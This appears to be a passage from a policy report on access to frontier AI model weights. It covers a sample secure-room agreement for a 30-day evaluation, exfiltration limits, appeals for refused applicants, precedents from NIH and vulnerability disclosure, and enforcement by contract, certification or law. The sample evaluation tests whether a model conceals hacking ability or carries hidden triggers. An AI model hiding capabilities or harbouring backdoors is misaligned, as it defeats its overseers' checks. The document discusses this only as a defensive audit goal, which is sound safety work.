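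Most of a developer's own employees can only query its models, so an evaluator given a desk and a badge may not be able to do more. As Constantin describes them, the promises do not specify whether evaluators may examine a model's internals, who can end their access, or whether the developer can delay publication. These details matter most when an evaluator finds something that would postpone a profitable release.

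Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. In the United States, financial auditors follow common standards and legal rules on independence. Casper and colleagues also rightly note that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry knowledge to a competitor, because developers constantly recruit from each other.

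### An invented example: 30 days with the weights

Suppose a non-profit evaluator with 12 staff asks to read the weights of an unreleased trillion-weight model for 30 days. It wants to test whether the model conceals an ability to hack or has hidden triggers. Query-only access would not be enough, because the evaluator needs to compute gradients, read internal signals and train the model further. It does not need to take the weights off-site, and the developer offers full access (AL3) in a secure room on its premises.

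The two sides could agree on these terms:

1. The evaluator uses the model only to test for concealed hacking ability and hidden triggers. The developer gives it the hash of the version under test.
2. The evaluator discloses its funders. Its team members hold no shares in the developer or a competitor, and do not work for either for six months afterwards.
3. An outside firm tests the evaluator's laptops and accounts before the start. The evaluator writes and debugs its tests on a small substitute model.
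4. Four named people may enter the room, always at least two at a time, and each has a hardware key. No subcontractor gets access.
5. The team may read the weights, run any test and train temporary copies. All copies stay on the room's machines, which have no internet connection.
6. The team may take out up to 100 megabytes of results a day, after a developer employee has checked them for weights and design secrets.
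7. The machines log every operation. Only the developer's security staff may read the logs, and nobody may train a model on the evaluator's questions.
8. The evaluator may keep transcripts for one year to support its findings. It may not use them to train any other model or share them without consent.
9. Each side reports a suspected leak within 24 hours. The evaluator reports an urgent danger to the developer within 24 hours and to a named government contact within 72.
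10. The 30 days start when the test tools work. Accounts then expire automatically, but the developer adds any days lost to faults or to a change of model.
11. The developer may suspend access at once over a security concern. It gives written reasons within one working day, and an independent arbiter decides within three more.
12. At the end, the developer erases the temporary copies in front of the evaluator, which certifies that it holds no weights.
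13. The evaluator may publish its conclusions and must state what access it had. The developer has 14 days to request the removal of dangerous details, and the arbiter settles disputes.
14. The developer pays a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result.

Term 6 allows at most 3 gigabytes of data to leave over 30 days. A compressed copy of the model would take up 500 gigabytes, so a team that used the whole allowance for theft would get 0.6% of it. Someone who smuggled in a camera would need 200 million photographs to copy all the weights, at 5,000 weights per photograph. A camera is a much bigger threat to the developer's design secrets, because they may fit on one page.

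Thirty calendar days leave little slack, because they contain only 20 to 22 weekdays and Charnock and colleagues associate this level of access with more than 20 business days. One public holiday or a week of broken tools could spoil the evaluation, so the team practises on a substitute model first. This idea comes from Casper and colleagues, who describe letting auditors develop tests on mock versions before running them on the real model.

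The arbiter protects both the developer and the auditor. Casper and colleagues note that some requests for internal signals could let an auditor reconstruct weights, so a developer needs a way to object. But a developer could also raise a false security concern when an audit starts to produce embarrassing results.

If the evaluator instead wanted the file on its own servers, the developer would have to rely on a small organisation that attackers would have good reason to target to keep its promises on outgoing data, logging, expiry and deletion. The developer should refuse unless the evaluator can name a test that is impossible in the secure room.

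### What fairness to outsiders requires

Good terms with a recipient do not help the organisations that a developer turns down. It does not owe them access, but it can give them a fair decision. The developer should publish its criteria and give reasons for a refusal, even if it can say only that an applicant failed the security check. Someone who did not make the first decision should hear appeals.

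Appeals have to be quick. If a model leads for seven weeks, and an applicant waits two weeks for a refusal and four more for a successful appeal, they get one week of access while it is still the best model.

Staff who sell a product should not decide on applications from its competitors, and existing partners should not vote on applications from their rivals. Any exclusive period should have an end date. When it ends, the developer should either offer the same access to everyone who meets the criteria or publish a reason for an extension. Each year, an outside reviewer could check whether the criteria explain why, say, 20 applications were accepted and 20 others were refused.

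These steps take staff time, and published criteria help dishonest applicants prepare. A developer with thousands of applicants for hosted use may have to automate most decisions, but for a handful of weight recipients, the work is small compared with what is at stake.

### Aspen Digital's proposal and two precedents

Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, published a proposal for "Responsible Advanced Access" to models with strong hacking abilities. The authors want a public framework that answers five questions:

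- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do organisations get access?
- Who convenes and coordinates the process?
- Who defines the rules and the consequences of breaking them?

The template for a trust-based access agreement is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately and gives the owner time to repair it. The paper argues that transparent rules for handling flaws made security work faster, but gives no figures. It also warns that a developer that chooses partners on its own will overlook parts of the infrastructure it knows little about. That is plausible, since a phone network and a power station run on very different software.

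The comparison is weaker on the choice of recipients. A flaw in a company's software largely determines who should hear about it first, but a powerful model could help almost anyone. Disclosure also usually has a deadline, after which everyone learns about the flaw, while access to a model can stay exclusive indefinitely. Disclosure norms also took a long time to form. The first coordination centre opened in 1988, and the cited international standard on disclosure first appeared in 2014.

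The five questions cover eligibility, duties and penalties well, but they don't address the depth of access, so the same answers could apply to a bank that sends queries and a company that wants the weights. They also leave out appeals, conflicts of interest and proof of deletion. The authors believe that existing advisory and coordinating bodies have enough authority and that no heavy regulation is needed, but an advisory committee cannot make a developer admit or refuse anyone. All four authors work for Comcast, a communications company that would probably qualify under their criterion of serious disruption to the public. That is a reason for somebody else to apply the criterion, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong.

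Biomedical research has more experience with individual applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to a large collection of genetic data. A senior researcher describes a project, the researcher's institution co-signs the application, and a committee checks that the project fits what the donors consented to. Approval lasts a year at a time, and NIH publishes a summary of each approved project. Researchers must report security incidents within 24 hours and destroy the data when they finish.

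Much of this would also work well for model weights, particularly the co-signature, because an institution has more to lose than one employee. The NIH committee also has little commercial interest in which applicants get access, unlike a developer choosing among its customers. But downloaded data are as hard to recall as downloaded weights. UK Biobank, a health study of half a million people, has largely replaced downloads with a cloud platform where researchers analyse the data. This supports having evaluators work with the weights in a secure room instead of giving them a copy.

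Governments also have rules for deciding whether to disclose software flaws they have found or to keep them for spying. The United States published its rules in 2017. Officials from agencies that attack computer systems and agencies that defend them decide together, using public criteria such as how widely people use the affected product. Every year, they reconsider each flaw they have kept secret. Developers could manage their lists of partners the same way, with public criteria, private decisions and annual review.

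The process is a poor model for appeals and outside review. A software company cannot challenge a decision about a flaw it has never heard of. The NSA, which uses flaws for spying, also runs the process's secretariat. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot judge the balance between the two. For the same reason, a developer should publish its number of refusals as well as its number of partners.

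### Contract, certification or law

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compare four ways to enforce security standards for AI developers, rating each by their own judgement. Relying only on contracts with recipients is closest to their self-regulation option, though it is not one of the four.

| Approach | Who checks | Penalty | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the company itself | Mostly pressure from the market | Low | Low |
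| Industry certification | Outside assessors and an industry committee | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Authorisation to sell to the US government | Outside assessors | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Standards in law | Government inspectors and testers | Rising penalties, up to suspension | High | High |

The parties can draw up a contract quickly and fit it to a single case. The main objection is that compensation comes after the harm and may far exceed what the recipient can pay. If an evaluator with $5 million in assets leaks a model that causes $1 billion of damage, it can cover at most 0.5% of the loss. The victims, who did not sign the contract, may have no claim under it. Insurance would help a little, and it would give the insurer a reason to check the evaluator's security.

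Certification saves repeated work. If 10 developers each assess the same 50 recipients, they carry out 500 assessments, while shared certificates require only 50. Certification also suits small recipients, which could not answer 10 different questionnaires. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry scheme to set weaker standards to attract members. Competitors running the scheme could also use it to keep others out. Toh and Jain prefer independent certifiers to developers, which nobody checks, and to regulators, which they consider slow and imprecise. Even an independent certificate describes a recipient's security on the day of the assessment and may be out of date by the time the weights arrive.

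Authorisation for federal use gives the government influence without a new law, but only over companies that want to sell to it. A foreign hospital or a small evaluator would have little reason to take part.

A law could go much further than an agreement. The version that Mitch and colleagues describe includes inspections, security tests in which the government tries to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. It applies to developers, but lawmakers could extend it to anyone who holds a frontier model's weights, and punish people who pass on a copy even if they never signed an agreement. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow innovation and create barriers for small firms. If only large companies could afford to comply, independent evaluators might lose the access that makes them useful. A national law also has limited reach abroad, and a government that receives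 models itself would be enforcing rules on its own agencies.

Mitch and colleagues recommend requirements in proportion to the risk. By that principle, a contract is probably enough for ordinary hosted queries, because the developer can cut off a recipient that breaks the terms. Certification makes sense for recipients that use a model without its safeguards or examine its internals on the developer's machines. Giving a recipient a readable copy of the weights justifies the burden of legal standards, because neither a certificate nor a court can bring the weights back. Until such standards exist, a developer asked for a copy has good reason to offer access in a supervised room instead.
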